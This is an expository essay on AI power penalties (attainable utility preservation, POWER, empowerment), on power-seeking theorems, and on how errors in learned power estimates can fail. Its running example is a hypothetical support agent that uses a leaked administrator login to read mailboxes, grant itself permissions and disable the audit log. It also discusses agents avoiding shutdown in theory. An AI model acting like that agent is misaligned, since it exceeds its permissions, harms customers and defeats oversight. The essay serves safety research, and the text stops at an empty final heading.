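# Task reward, power, and errors in learned power penalties

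## What a power penalty is and where its estimates might fail

A power penalty is a number that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when an action would make the agent more able to shape the world. The idea comes from research on side effects. Designers can rarely specify everything they care about, so an agent pursuing its specified reward may do harm that nobody thought to forbid, and a powerful agent may do harm that nobody can undo. With a power penalty, designers penalize gains in power in general instead of listing every forbidden outcome.

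In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an agent's "empowerment", an information-theoretic measure of control. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced a more developed proposal, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in *Conservative Agency* (2019). Either penalty works only as well as its measure of power, and outside toy problems that measure is a learned estimate, which can be wrong.

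### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback. At each moment the world is in some state $s$, meaning everything that matters for what happens next. The agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The agent also receives a reward, a number that designers attach to states or actions to mark progress on the task. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

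The agent maximizes its discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that maximized only its immediate reward would do badly at anything that needs preparation. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts for about 0.73, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10.

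A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The optimal value function, $V^*_R(s)$, gives the expected return from state $s$ under the best possible policy for reward function $R$. The optimal Q-function, or action value, $Q^*_R(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

### Three measures of power

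In ordinary speech, power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes. Money is the usual example because it helps with almost any goal. Researchers have defined power formally in several ways that differ in important respects.

Attainable utility is the simplest measure of power. It is the optimal value $V^*_R(s)$, the best return the agent could get from state $s$ under one reward function $R$, so it measures power with respect to a single goal. An agent locked out of a storeroom has low attainable utility for a reward that depends on the storeroom's contents, but may have high attainable utility for another reward.

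POWER, in capitals, averages attainable utility over many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

The formula takes a reward function $R$ drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal D$, finds the best return from $s$ under $R$, and subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent could not control. It then averages this difference over the draws. The fraction in front cancels the growth of returns as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

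Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end, which the agent can never leave, has POWER 1/2, because the agent collects that one state's reward for ever and the average reward is 1/2. If the agent can either stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, POWER rises to 2/3, the average of the larger of two uniform draws. If the agent can visit the neighbour but must come straight back, it can collect the neighbour's reward at most every other step, and POWER falls between these two values (about 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$).

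All these numbers depend on $\mathcal D$. As Turner and colleagues point out, a distribution that puts all the reward on the dead end makes the dead end the most powerful state. They therefore compare states across most distributions at once, and use the same approach to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek POWER.

Empowerment does without goals altogether. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, survey the work that followed. Treat the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and its later sensor readings as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that the choice of actions could carry about what the agent later observes:

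$$\mathfrak E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state $S'$, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. Without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a 10×10 maze in which the agent can move in four directions or stand still. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cells to 5.52 bits in the most open ones, corresponding to 11 and 46 reachable cells.

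Since empowerment counts reachable outcomes whether or not any goal depends on them, it can disagree badly with the goal-based measures. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a small example in which a robot assistant controls which parts of the environment respond to a person. In one arrangement, she can flip any of seven switches over three steps but cannot reach any of her four possible goals, and her empowerment is 9 bits. In the other, the switches are dead and she can attain every goal, and her empowerment is about 3.7 bits. The measures agree more in less contrived settings. In the paper's simulation of 1,000 random environments, the average rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with goal attainment was 0.58, though the simulation had no useless switches,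 which favours agreement.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In an open grid with a pushable box, standing near the box raises empowerment only if the agent's sensors detect where the box is.

### The penalized objective

A penalized agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\hat P(s,a).$$

$R(s,a)$ is the task reward, and $\hat P(s,a)$ is the estimated power that the action would give the agent. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much task reward is subtracted for each unit of estimated power. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty, and if $\lambda$ is large enough, almost no action is worth taking.

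AUP fills in the power term with attainable utilities. The designers choose $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task, and assume that the agent has a do-nothing action, written $\varnothing$. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli use in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), the agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{d_1+d_2+\dots+d_n}{n},\qquad\text{where } d_k=\lvert Q^*_k(s,a)-Q^*_k(s,\varnothing)\rvert.$$

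For each auxiliary reward function, the formula takes the absolute difference between the best return available after the action and the best return available after doing nothing, then averages these differences. Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, with action values of 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing and 5 and 4 if it acts. The changes are 1 and 2, the average is 1.5, and at $\lambda = 0.4$ the penalty is 0.6. An action with this penalty is worth taking if it earns 1 on the task but not if it earns 0.5.

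The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Comparing the world with its starting state instead would penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing it with a world in which the agent had never acted could lead the agent to undo its own work. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to match the comparison world. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains with the case of an agent that is about to be shut down. Hiding would raise its attainable utilities compared with shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

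Turner later aimed the penalty more directly at power. In *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman*, a 2020 post on his blog TurnTrout, he proposed penalizing only increases in power. He also considered using a survival reward, worth 1 whenever the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise, as a proxy for power, but found a flaw. An agent could build a machine that holds its ability to survive at the old level whenever it tries to use that ability, then gain as much power as it likes without increasing the penalty. He proposed measuring the agent's ability to do its own task instead. The flaw in the survival measure would remain even if the agent computed that measure perfectly. An estimation error, by contrast, occurs when the agent computes the wrong value, which can happen even if the measure is sound.

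Turner has since added a warning to the top of the post that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. So a network trained on a penalized reward might not become an agent that chooses actions by their penalized score.

Even when the penalty works, it holds back a well-meaning agent as much as a dangerous one, as Turner concedes in another post on TurnTrout. It also concerns only the agent's own power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) groups AUP with measures of the options an agent's actions close off from the agent's own perspective, which don't measure what people can do.

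### Why designers have to estimate power

The gridworlds in *Conservative Agency* have a few dozen states, so a table can hold an entry for every state and action. SafeLife, the video game Turner and colleagues moved to in 2020, has billions of states, so a learned network approximates each optimal Q-function in the penalty. POWER is even harder to compute exactly, because it requires solving the whole environment again for each reward function in the average.

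Empowerment is hard to compute for a different reason. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so five actions make 3,125 sequences of length five and nearly ten million of length ten. When outcomes are random, a program also has to search for the best distribution over those sequences by repeated approximation, which *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judged to require too much computation for a robot to do while operating. An agent that computes its own empowerment also relies on its model of the world, so flaws in the model lead to errors in the estimate.

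Text-based agents raise a further difficulty, because a program that counts how often each action leads to each state will treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two different places. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) avoid this by training neural networks on logged sessions, split into triples of observation, action and later observation. The networks learn to pick out the later observation that actually occurred, rather than ones from other sessions, once with the action as an input and once without it. The improvement from including the action is their estimate of how much the action shaped the future. In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, small enough that the true values could also be computed, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

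Unlike channel capacity, this quantity measures the influence the agent exerts under the policy it actually follows, rather than the most it could exert under any policy, and this difference matters for a penalty. The estimator uses only logs of what agents did.

### An agent that clears support tickets

For example, a software agent might handle support tickets for a company. The state consists of the queue, the ticket on the screen and the agent's permissions. The agent can look up an account, reply to a customer, issue a small refund or pass the ticket to a colleague, and it earns a reward of 1 for each ticket it resolves.

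A customer pastes a configuration file into a ticket, and the file contains a working administrator login. With that login, the agent could reset passwords and repair accounts directly, instead of sending a request to the IT department and waiting as it normally does. It could also read any mailbox, grant itself more permissions and switch off the audit log.

Suppose the agent resolves 10 tickets an hour by the ordinary route and 16 with the login. The ordinary route gives it 3 bits of power (8 distinguishable outcomes), the login gives it 8 bits (256 outcomes), and the designers set the penalty weight at 2 tickets per bit. With correct power estimates, the ordinary route scores $10 - 6 = 4$ and the login scores $16 - 16 = 0$, so the agent does not use the login.

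But the agent does not have correct figures. Its power estimator learned from a year of logs in which agents used only ordinary accounts, so its estimate for the administrator login is an extrapolation. The agent uses the login if the estimate is below 6 bits. An estimate of 4 bits, for example, gives the login a score of $16 - 8 = 8$. If the estimate is 10 bits, the login scores $-4$ and the agent chooses the ordinary route by a wider margin than it should.

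### The argument in four premises

Stated generally, the worry about the ticket agent runs as follows.

1. Among the options open to an agent, those that earn the most task reward tend to be those that give it the most power. This positive correlation is the link between reward and power.
2. High-power situations are rare in the data from which the power estimator learns.
3. Where its data are thin, the estimator makes large errors, and it often returns a figure below the true one, which makes the penalty too small.
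4. The agent takes whichever option has the best penalized score, so it favours options whose power the estimator has understated.

The link between task reward and power draws the agent toward the situations where the power estimate is least reliable, which makes errors in the estimate more dangerous than they would be if reward and power were unrelated.

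## Whether the most rewarding actions are also the most empowering

The first premise, that the best-rewarded options tend to confer the most power, sounds obvious. But people who defend it may mean any of three things:

- Power helps with most goals. For most reward functions that someone could write down, the best policy keeps many options open.
- For one given task, the states with high value are also the states with high power.
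- Among the best plans for a task, a plan that gives the agent more power also earns more reward.

A penalized agent has one task and chooses among its highest-ranked plans. The worry therefore depends on whether the best plans for that particular task are also the most empowering. Power's usefulness for most goals is relevant only if the agent's task resembles most goals.

A link across all of an agent's options can disappear among its best ones. Suppose the ticket agent has five options, with these true figures:

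| Option | Tickets per hour | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Log off | 0 | 0 |
| Pass every ticket to a colleague | 2 | 1 |
| Work by the ordinary route | 10 | 3 |
| Repair accounts with the administrator login | 16 | 8 |
| Use the login, and spend part of each hour granting itself more permissions | 12 | 10 |

Across the five options, the correlation between tickets and power is 0.87. But the most rewarding option, the login, gives the agent 8 bits of power, and the option with 10 bits yields four fewer tickets an hour. A smaller error is also enough to do harm with the login. At the earlier penalty weight, the login beats the ordinary route once its power is underestimated by more than 2 bits, whereas the 10-bit option does so only once its power is underestimated by more than 6 bits.

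### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known formal defence of the claim that power helps with most goals comes from Turner and colleagues. A small example illustrates the idea. An agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to one end state, and the right path leads to a room where the agent can choose among three. Once it enters an end state, it stays there permanently. Each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient enough that only the end state's reward matters.

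Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies on the right with probability 3/4. The expected maximum of $n$ uniform draws is $n/(n+1)$, so the agent can also expect more reward per step on the right (3/4) than on the left (1/2).

The odds of three to one don't depend on the uniform distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders, and the largest reward falls on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues call the set of all such reassignments the orbit of a reward function. They say an action is better for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative.

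Their proof works by swapping. Whenever a reward function makes the left path best, exchange the reward of the left end state with that of an end state on the right, and the right path becomes best. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, and the left can never win the count. (With three end states on the right there are three such partners, hence the odds above.)

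Turner and colleagues stress the application to shutdown, because they model shutdown, like the left path, as one state that the agent can never leave. They also apply the argument to Pac-Man. If the player moves toward a ghost and dies, the game stops at a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of final configurations. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from Pac-Man's score.

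The theorems concern optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, and Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. The theorems also require the options on the larger side to contain a relabelled copy of the options on the smaller side, a symmetry that irregular randomness in the environment can break. The results about where agents end up apply to agents that maximize average reward over the long run. Finally, "most" counts every reward function in an orbit equally, however unlikely anyone is to choose it.

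### Value and POWER on average

The fork concerns which action is best. The worry is about a correlation, and the definition of POWER yields a general fact about that too. Draw a task reward $R$ from the same distribution that defines POWER, and suppose every state has the same mean reward $m$. Rearranging the definition gives the average optimal value of a state:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s)\right]=m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}(s).$$

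Now take the covariance between optimal value and POWER across states, weighting the states equally or in any other fixed way, and average it over the draws of $R$. A state's POWER is the same number whichever $R$ comes up, so the averaging can be done before the covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[\text{Cov}_s\left(V^*_R,\text{POWER}\right)\right]=\text{Cov}_s\left(\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R\right],\text{POWER}\right)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{Var}_s\left(\text{POWER}\right).$$

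The constant $m$ drops out. A variance cannot be negative, so the average covariance cannot be either, and it is zero only if all states have the same POWER. The same reasoning applies to a choice between actions if we replace the state's value with the action's value and the state's POWER with the expected POWER of the next state. The multiplier is then $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$.

For example, the earlier dead end has POWER 1/2, and the state with a neighbour where the agent can settle has POWER 2/3. If the two states count equally, the variance of POWER is 1/144. At $\gamma=0.9$ the multiplier is 9, so the average covariance is 0.0625.

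For a single draw, the covariance can still be negative. The dead end's value is ten times its own reward, and the other state's value averages 6.5. Because the dead end's reward is uniform, the dead end is the more valuable state with probability $1-0.65$, or 35%. In those draws power and value go in opposite directions, even though the task is drawn at random from the right distribution.

The result is also close to a tautology, since POWER is itself an average of optimal values. The derivation adds a list of the conditions the result requires. If mean rewards differ between states, a further term appears, the covariance between a state's mean reward and its POWER, and this covariance can be negative. If the designers compute power over one set of reward functions and the task comes from elsewhere, the derivation implies nothing about the task. AUP allows this because its designers can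 choose the auxiliary reward functions freely.

A counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows that a positive average covariance doesn't make the most empowering action the best one for most tasks. From a junction, going north leads to a state from which the agent can still reach any of three end states, while going northeast leads to a state from which it can reach only two of them. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, north has POWER 3/4 and northeast 2/3. Yet north is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, those in which the end state that northeast rules out is the best. For the rest, north is a longer route to the best end state.

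With only two options, a correlation is either +1 or −1. At this junction the correlation between value and POWER is −1 for two thirds of reward functions, so it averages −1/3. The average covariance is still positive because it also depends on how much the options differ in value. The detour to the more powerful option delays the agent only briefly when reward and power conflict, but when they agree, skipping it would lose the agent the best end state and reduce its reward on every later step.

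### Why a task reward is not a random draw

Turner and colleagues say that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power under their conditions. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that reward functions without bad incentives may still be hard to specify.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that it is irrelevant to an agent whether going right is better on "most" reassignments of reward. The agent acts on the reward it has, and its expectations already account for any uncertainty about that reward. The count matters only to an outside observer who thinks the designers could easily have ended up with one of the reassigned reward functions, and Thorstad objects that nobody has argued for this. He gives the example of an agent that can help an old lady, mug her,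 insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning moral value among the four acts make some act other than helping the best one, but that is no reason to expect violence from an agent with even moderate moral motivation.

Thorstad's most inventive objection replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave, and in each one it does something like counting sheep. If a Dreamland with 96 such states is added to the fork above, the agent has 100 possible end states, and with independent uniform rewards the best one lies in Dreamland with probability 0.96. Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorems has two replies, both of which weaken the defender's position. One is that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. But then the number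 of states an option leads to predicts little, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is a single state fails too. The other reply is that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

Dreamland is also a problem for penalties. Under independent rewards its POWER is about 0.99, near the maximum of 1, so an agent would incur a large POWER penalty for going there.

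The underlying problem is the assumption that each state's reward is independent of every other's. Real task rewards depend on only a few features of the world. The login gives the ticket agent many more possible outcomes, but the reward counts only resolved tickets, so two outcomes that differ only in whose mailbox the agent has read earn it the same reward. The login is valuable because a few of the new outcomes involve closing tickets faster, and counting outcomes would not show whether any of them do.

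A designed reward may favour power more or less than a random one, depending on the task. A reward for profit, or for tickets per hour with no upper limit, may favour it more, because money and access help increase what the reward measures. A reward for finishing one job and then stopping may hardly favour it at all. The theorems don't settle which kind of task designers will choose.

Some of Thorstad's criticism concerns the claim that an agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes this from the claims that power would help an agent reach its goals and that the agent will pursue power. He argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal arguments establish the claim about disempowerment. But an understated penalty can lead to harm far short of that, and it has already failed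 if the ticket agent reads private mail and switches off the audit log.

His reason for separating the first two claims does matter for power penalties. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with similar scruples would value the login less, and its best option might be the ordinary route. In that case, the link between reward and power would be weak or negative. However, designers add a power penalty because they doubt that the task reward includes such scruples. The ticket reward includes none, so the estimated penalty has to replace all of them.

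Thorstad might answer that modern systems have moral scruples of their own. When he told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. That is some evidence of moral understanding in a chat, but little evidence about an agent that chooses actions by a penalized score, where moral understanding matters only if it changes the score.

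### Power that takes time to gain

An agent usually has to take time away from the task to gain power. Suppose the ticket agent has an eight-hour shift and can spend the first $k$ hours collecting permissions. It starts with 3 bits of power and a speed of 10 tickets an hour, and each hour of collecting raises its power by 1 bit and its speed by one ticket an hour. It resolves $(10+k)(8-k)$ tickets in the shift.

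| Hours spent collecting | Power (bits) | Tickets in an 8-hour shift | Tickets in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 80 | 400 |
| 1 | 4 | 77 | 429 |
| 2 | 5 | 72 | 456 |
| 3 | 6 | 65 | 481 |
| 4 | 7 | 56 | 504 |

Over the eight-hour shift, the correlation between power and reward is −0.98. The permissions make the agent faster, so power is useful for the task, but the shift ends before the extra speed makes up for the hours lost collecting them. An agent that maximizes tickets therefore collects no permissions, and the task reward does not add to any push toward power from errors in its power estimates.

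If the job lasts 40 hours instead of 8, four hours of collecting bring in 104 extra tickets, and the correlation is above 0.99. With these figures, the first hour of collecting gains more tickets than it loses when the job lasts more than 11 hours. The discount factor has a similar effect in the covariance formula, where the multiplier $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 1 at $\gamma=0.5$, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. All else being equal, designers strengthen the link between reward and power when they give an agent longer tasks or train it to weigh the distant future more heavily.

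### Options that include other options

Power helps with every task, including the one the designers chose, when it expands an agent's options in every direction without removing any. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models a choice as a decision tree and measures power by the set of lotteries an agent could bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If situation A offers every lottery that situation B offers and others, then A is worth at least as much as B to any agent that maximizes expected utility. If A extends B's set in every direction, A is worth strictly more to every such agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney suggests that resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to this, though he admits that the comparison involves a good deal of idealization.

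Survival nearly fits the pattern too, because an agent that is still running could do nothing, and the result would be roughly what would have happened without it. The login also fits, because an agent that has it can still send every request to the IT department and wait. Its best possible ticket count therefore cannot fall if getting the login used no time or other resources. The count rises only if the login gives the agent a faster way to resolve tickets.

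An agent may also accept risks to reach a more powerful position. Suppose its present position is worth 0.5 to it, the more powerful one 0.8, and failure 0. It will take the gamble as long as the chance of failure is below 37.5%, because $0.8 \times (1-0.375)=0.5$.

But in practice, as Tarsney says, one option rarely includes another completely. Most choices open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict, for agents whose goals are unknown, which of two situations they are more likely to choose. The proof uses two options that suit different kinds of agent. With four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance for each of the rest.

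An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will prefer the option that lets it rule that outcome out, because it is then certain to be satisfied, while the alternative would satisfy it with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the alternative, which gives it that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option gives more power therefore depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

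A penalty has to assign a number to each option, so it cannot leave such pairs unranked. If one option gets a higher number, one of the two agents values the other option more, so for that agent the more rewarding option has less measured power. If both options get the same number, the measure does not help predict either agent's choice.

When an agent has a chance of nearly absolute power, its particular goal hardly matters, and neither does whether designers' rewards resemble random draws. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no situation can be worth more than that to an agent, whatever its task. The value of a situation changes smoothly with the set of available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The link between reward and power may therefore be most dependable for the options that designers most want to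 prevent.

Tarsney names two exceptions, and both are common in present-day work. First, the agent may already expect a very good result without more power. If customers send only 10 tickets an hour, the ordinary route resolves all of them, and the login gets the agent no extra reward. Second, trying to gain power may lose the agent more than it gains, as often happens in a world of many competing parties where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power. He concludes that in such a world, knowing that power is useful may help relatively little in predicting what agents will do.

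He also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. If we knew nothing about an agent's preferences, he suggests, we should think it as likely to dislike seeking power as to like it, so this possibility would not reverse the general tendency. A penalized agent is different because its designers gave it this dislike on purpose, but the strength of the dislike depends on the power estimate.

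### Goals that training leaves open

Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real agents are anywhere near random, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a way to apply the theorems without assuming that they are. In their account, training shapes an agent's goals, but only in the situations that occur in training. Many reward functions are consistent with everything the agent did in those situations but differ elsewhere, and Krakovna and Kramar call these the training-compatible goal set.

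In the video game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a state it has never seen, where it can either shut down or carry on. Swapping rewards between unseen states doesn't affect behaviour in training, so the swapping argument applies within the training-compatible set. In their model, the agent collects the reward of the shutdown state once but can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit often enough makes carrying on best. Suppose there are $n$ such states. Of the goals in each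 orbit that make one choice better than the other, at least $n/(n+1)$ make carrying on better, or 90% if $n = 9$.

The agent visits a state "often enough" if its discounted number of visits there is greater than 1, which depends on the discount factor. A state where the agent can stay qualifies at $\gamma=0.9$ only if the agent can reach it within 22 steps, and at $\gamma=0.99$ only if the agent can reach it within 459 steps. A patient agent therefore has many more reasons to carry on, as the ticket agent did in the longer week.

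Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions the argument depends on: the agent learns a goal at all, training selects that goal at random from the compatible set, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent cannot return from the new state to any state it saw in training. The argument depends most on the random selection. Training may well favour simple goals, or goals that resemble the intended one, and then counting compatible goals gives the wrong odds. Thorstad makes the related objection that examples of agents learning the wrong goal often involve very simple systems, and that the range of possible mistakes narrows as training covers more situations. A model trained on text about nearly everything can explain why an agent rewarded for opening chests should not merely hoard keys.

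The ticket agent violates the assumption that an agent can't return to familiar states. After taking the login, it still works through the same queue and constantly returns to the state in which a ticket has just closed, and its training has fixed the value of that state. The intended goal of resolving tickets is enough to make the login attractive, without a strange goal that happens to fit the agent's training.

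## How closely reward and power go together in tested agents

In theory, the link between reward and power depends on the task, and there are few measurements on real agents. Song and colleagues compared the estimated influence of language-model agents with the reward they earned. Two other teams counted how often agents took access or resources they had not been granted. Another team tracked how readily one model endorsed such behaviour in writing over the course of its training.

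### Estimating influence from logs

Song and colleagues wanted to rate agents without writing a benchmark for each environment. If influence goes with success, they reasoned, an estimate of influence could partly stand in for a score. Their method, EELMA, is the estimator described earlier, which compares predictions of a later observation made with and without the agent's action. One network, $\phi$, turns a step of a session into a list of numbers, using the observation $o$ either alone or with the action $a$. Another, $\psi$, does the same for a later observation $o_*$, usually a near one and sometimes a distant one. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up gives a score for how well they fit. The estimate is the average over all steps of

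$$\phi(o,a)^\top\psi(o_*)-\phi(o)^\top\psi(o_*).$$

If the networks have learned well, this difference is close to the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability of the later observation given the action, divided by its probability averaged over the actions the agent might have taken. If typing a password makes an administration page four times as likely as it is on average, that page contributes 2 bits.

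Song and colleagues had a language model reword the text gridworld's observations in many ways. On the reworded observations, a program that counted transitions had a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 bits for EELMA.

The gridworld and Tower of Hanoi experiments also compared different versions of the agents, and in each comparison the agents with more influence tended to earn more reward. In the gridworld, an agent that could not write out its reasoning before acting had only 0.01 bits of influence, compared with 0.19 for one that could. Longer memory and some larger models also raised influence.

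### Correlations between models

WebArena is a harder test, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. Song and colleagues ran four models on four of its domains. Their reward is discounted, so slower successes earn less. They give these figures for the three OpenAI models, with influence in bits first and reward second:

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
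| GitLab (a site for hosting code) | 0.42 / 0.032 | 0.51 / 0.063 | 0.38 / 0.035 |
| Reddit | 0.42 / 0.015 | 0.71 / 0.054 | 0.39 / 0.032 |
| Shopping administration | 0.36 / 0.046 | 0.46 / 0.069 | 0.36 / 0.060 |
| Shopping | 0.50 / 0.070 | 0.69 / 0.066 | 0.55 / 0.059 |

For the first three domains, they report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but a rank correlation over four models without ties can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. The figures are probably ordinary correlations, which across the three models in the table are 0.94 for GitLab, 0.86 for Reddit and 0.83 for shopping administration.

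With only three models, a correlation between reward and influence rests almost entirely on GPT-4o, which leads on both measures in all three domains. The other two models support the link less, since o3 earned more reward than GPT-4o-mini on GitLab and Reddit with slightly less influence.

In the Shopping domain, reward did not rise with influence, and GPT-4o-mini earned the most reward and had the least influence. Song and colleagues suggest that the hard part of those tasks is reasoning about prices once the agent has found the right pages. All three models already had plenty of influence, and more would not have helped them compare prices.

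The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on Reddit but had about as much estimated influence as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 Reddit sessions it left the test site, mostly for the real Reddit, which had many new pages to visit but none that counted toward the task. Song and colleagues say that this artificially inflated the estimate, though they also describe the control as genuine but irrelevant to the task. If the control was genuine, a power penalty should apply to it. But a penalized agent would have little reason to leave the test site, because its task reward would be lower on the real one.

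Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the rank correlation between influence and reward was 0.39. This is well above the correlation for any of the simpler measures tested, such as the variety of pages visited (0.16), but it falls short of the roughly 0.5 needed for significance at the 5% level with 16 points.

They also tested three sizes of a Qwen model on τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On the airline tasks, influence rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. On the retail tasks, influence fell as model size rose. The models passed only 3% to 7% of those tasks, and the smaller ones invented many different invalid tool calls. Each invalid call produced its own error message, so the estimate counted these calls as influence over what the agent saw next. The error messages resemble the useless switches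 in the example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, since they raise empowerment without helping anyone reach a goal.

### Why a comparison of models is indirect evidence

Every correlation in the WebArena and τ-bench results compares different models, but the first premise of the worry is about the options open to a single agent. A more capable model is likely to get more done and also to have more effect on its surroundings, so reward and power can rise together across models even if, for each model, the more empowering option earns less reward.

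Suppose two agents can each resolve tickets by the ordinary route or with a borrowed login. The weak agent resolves 4 tickets an hour by the ordinary route, with 2 bits of power, and 3 with the login, with 3 bits. The strong agent resolves 10 by the ordinary route, with 5 bits, and 9 with the login, with 6 bits. Averaged over the two options, the strong agent resolves more tickets and has more power. But within each agent, the correlation between tickets and power is −1, and neither has a task-based reason to use the login because it resolves fewer tickets.

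The estimate also reflects only what the agent does under its own policy, so it depends on the agent's competence. If an agent never finds the login page, the estimate leaves out the access it could have had. That makes sense for rating agents, but it strengthens the correlation with reward for a reason unrelated to power being useful.

Song and colleagues expected their correlation because of a theorem by Myers and colleagues (2024), in which an agent's empowerment sets a lower bound on its average reward. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread uniformly at random over the environment's states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it chooses better actions with higher probability. The assumption about rewards is close to the one that Thorstad rejects for the power-seeking theorems, and it doesn't hold for shopping tasks, whose rewards aren't drawn at random.

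### One agent logging in

One experiment by Song and colleagues compares actions by the same agent. They changed the shopping administration site so that agents started logged out. Before doing any of the 182 tasks, an agent had to find a page listing usernames and passwords and log in with the right ones. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 sessions when it could remember its previous step. It failed in all 20 sessions without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

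Typing a valid username or password scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.094. (True influence cannot be negative, so the negative score is an approximation error.) Most of the difference came from the passwords. Valid and invalid usernames did not differ significantly, partly because the agent typed only 22 invalid ones. A valid username also gives the agent nothing until it enters the right password.

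An estimator trained without task rewards can identify when an agent gains access. This is encouraging for power penalties, at least for a login that appears more than a hundred times in the estimator's logs.

The experiment gives less evidence about the link between reward and power. The two rise together here because the experimenters put every task behind the login, so an agent can complete nothing without it. Logging in was also the proper way to do the work. The ticket agent, by contrast, already has a permitted way to resolve 10 tickets an hour without the administrator login. The experiment does not show whether an agent with a working ordinary route would earn more reward by taking extra access.

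### When the permitted route fails

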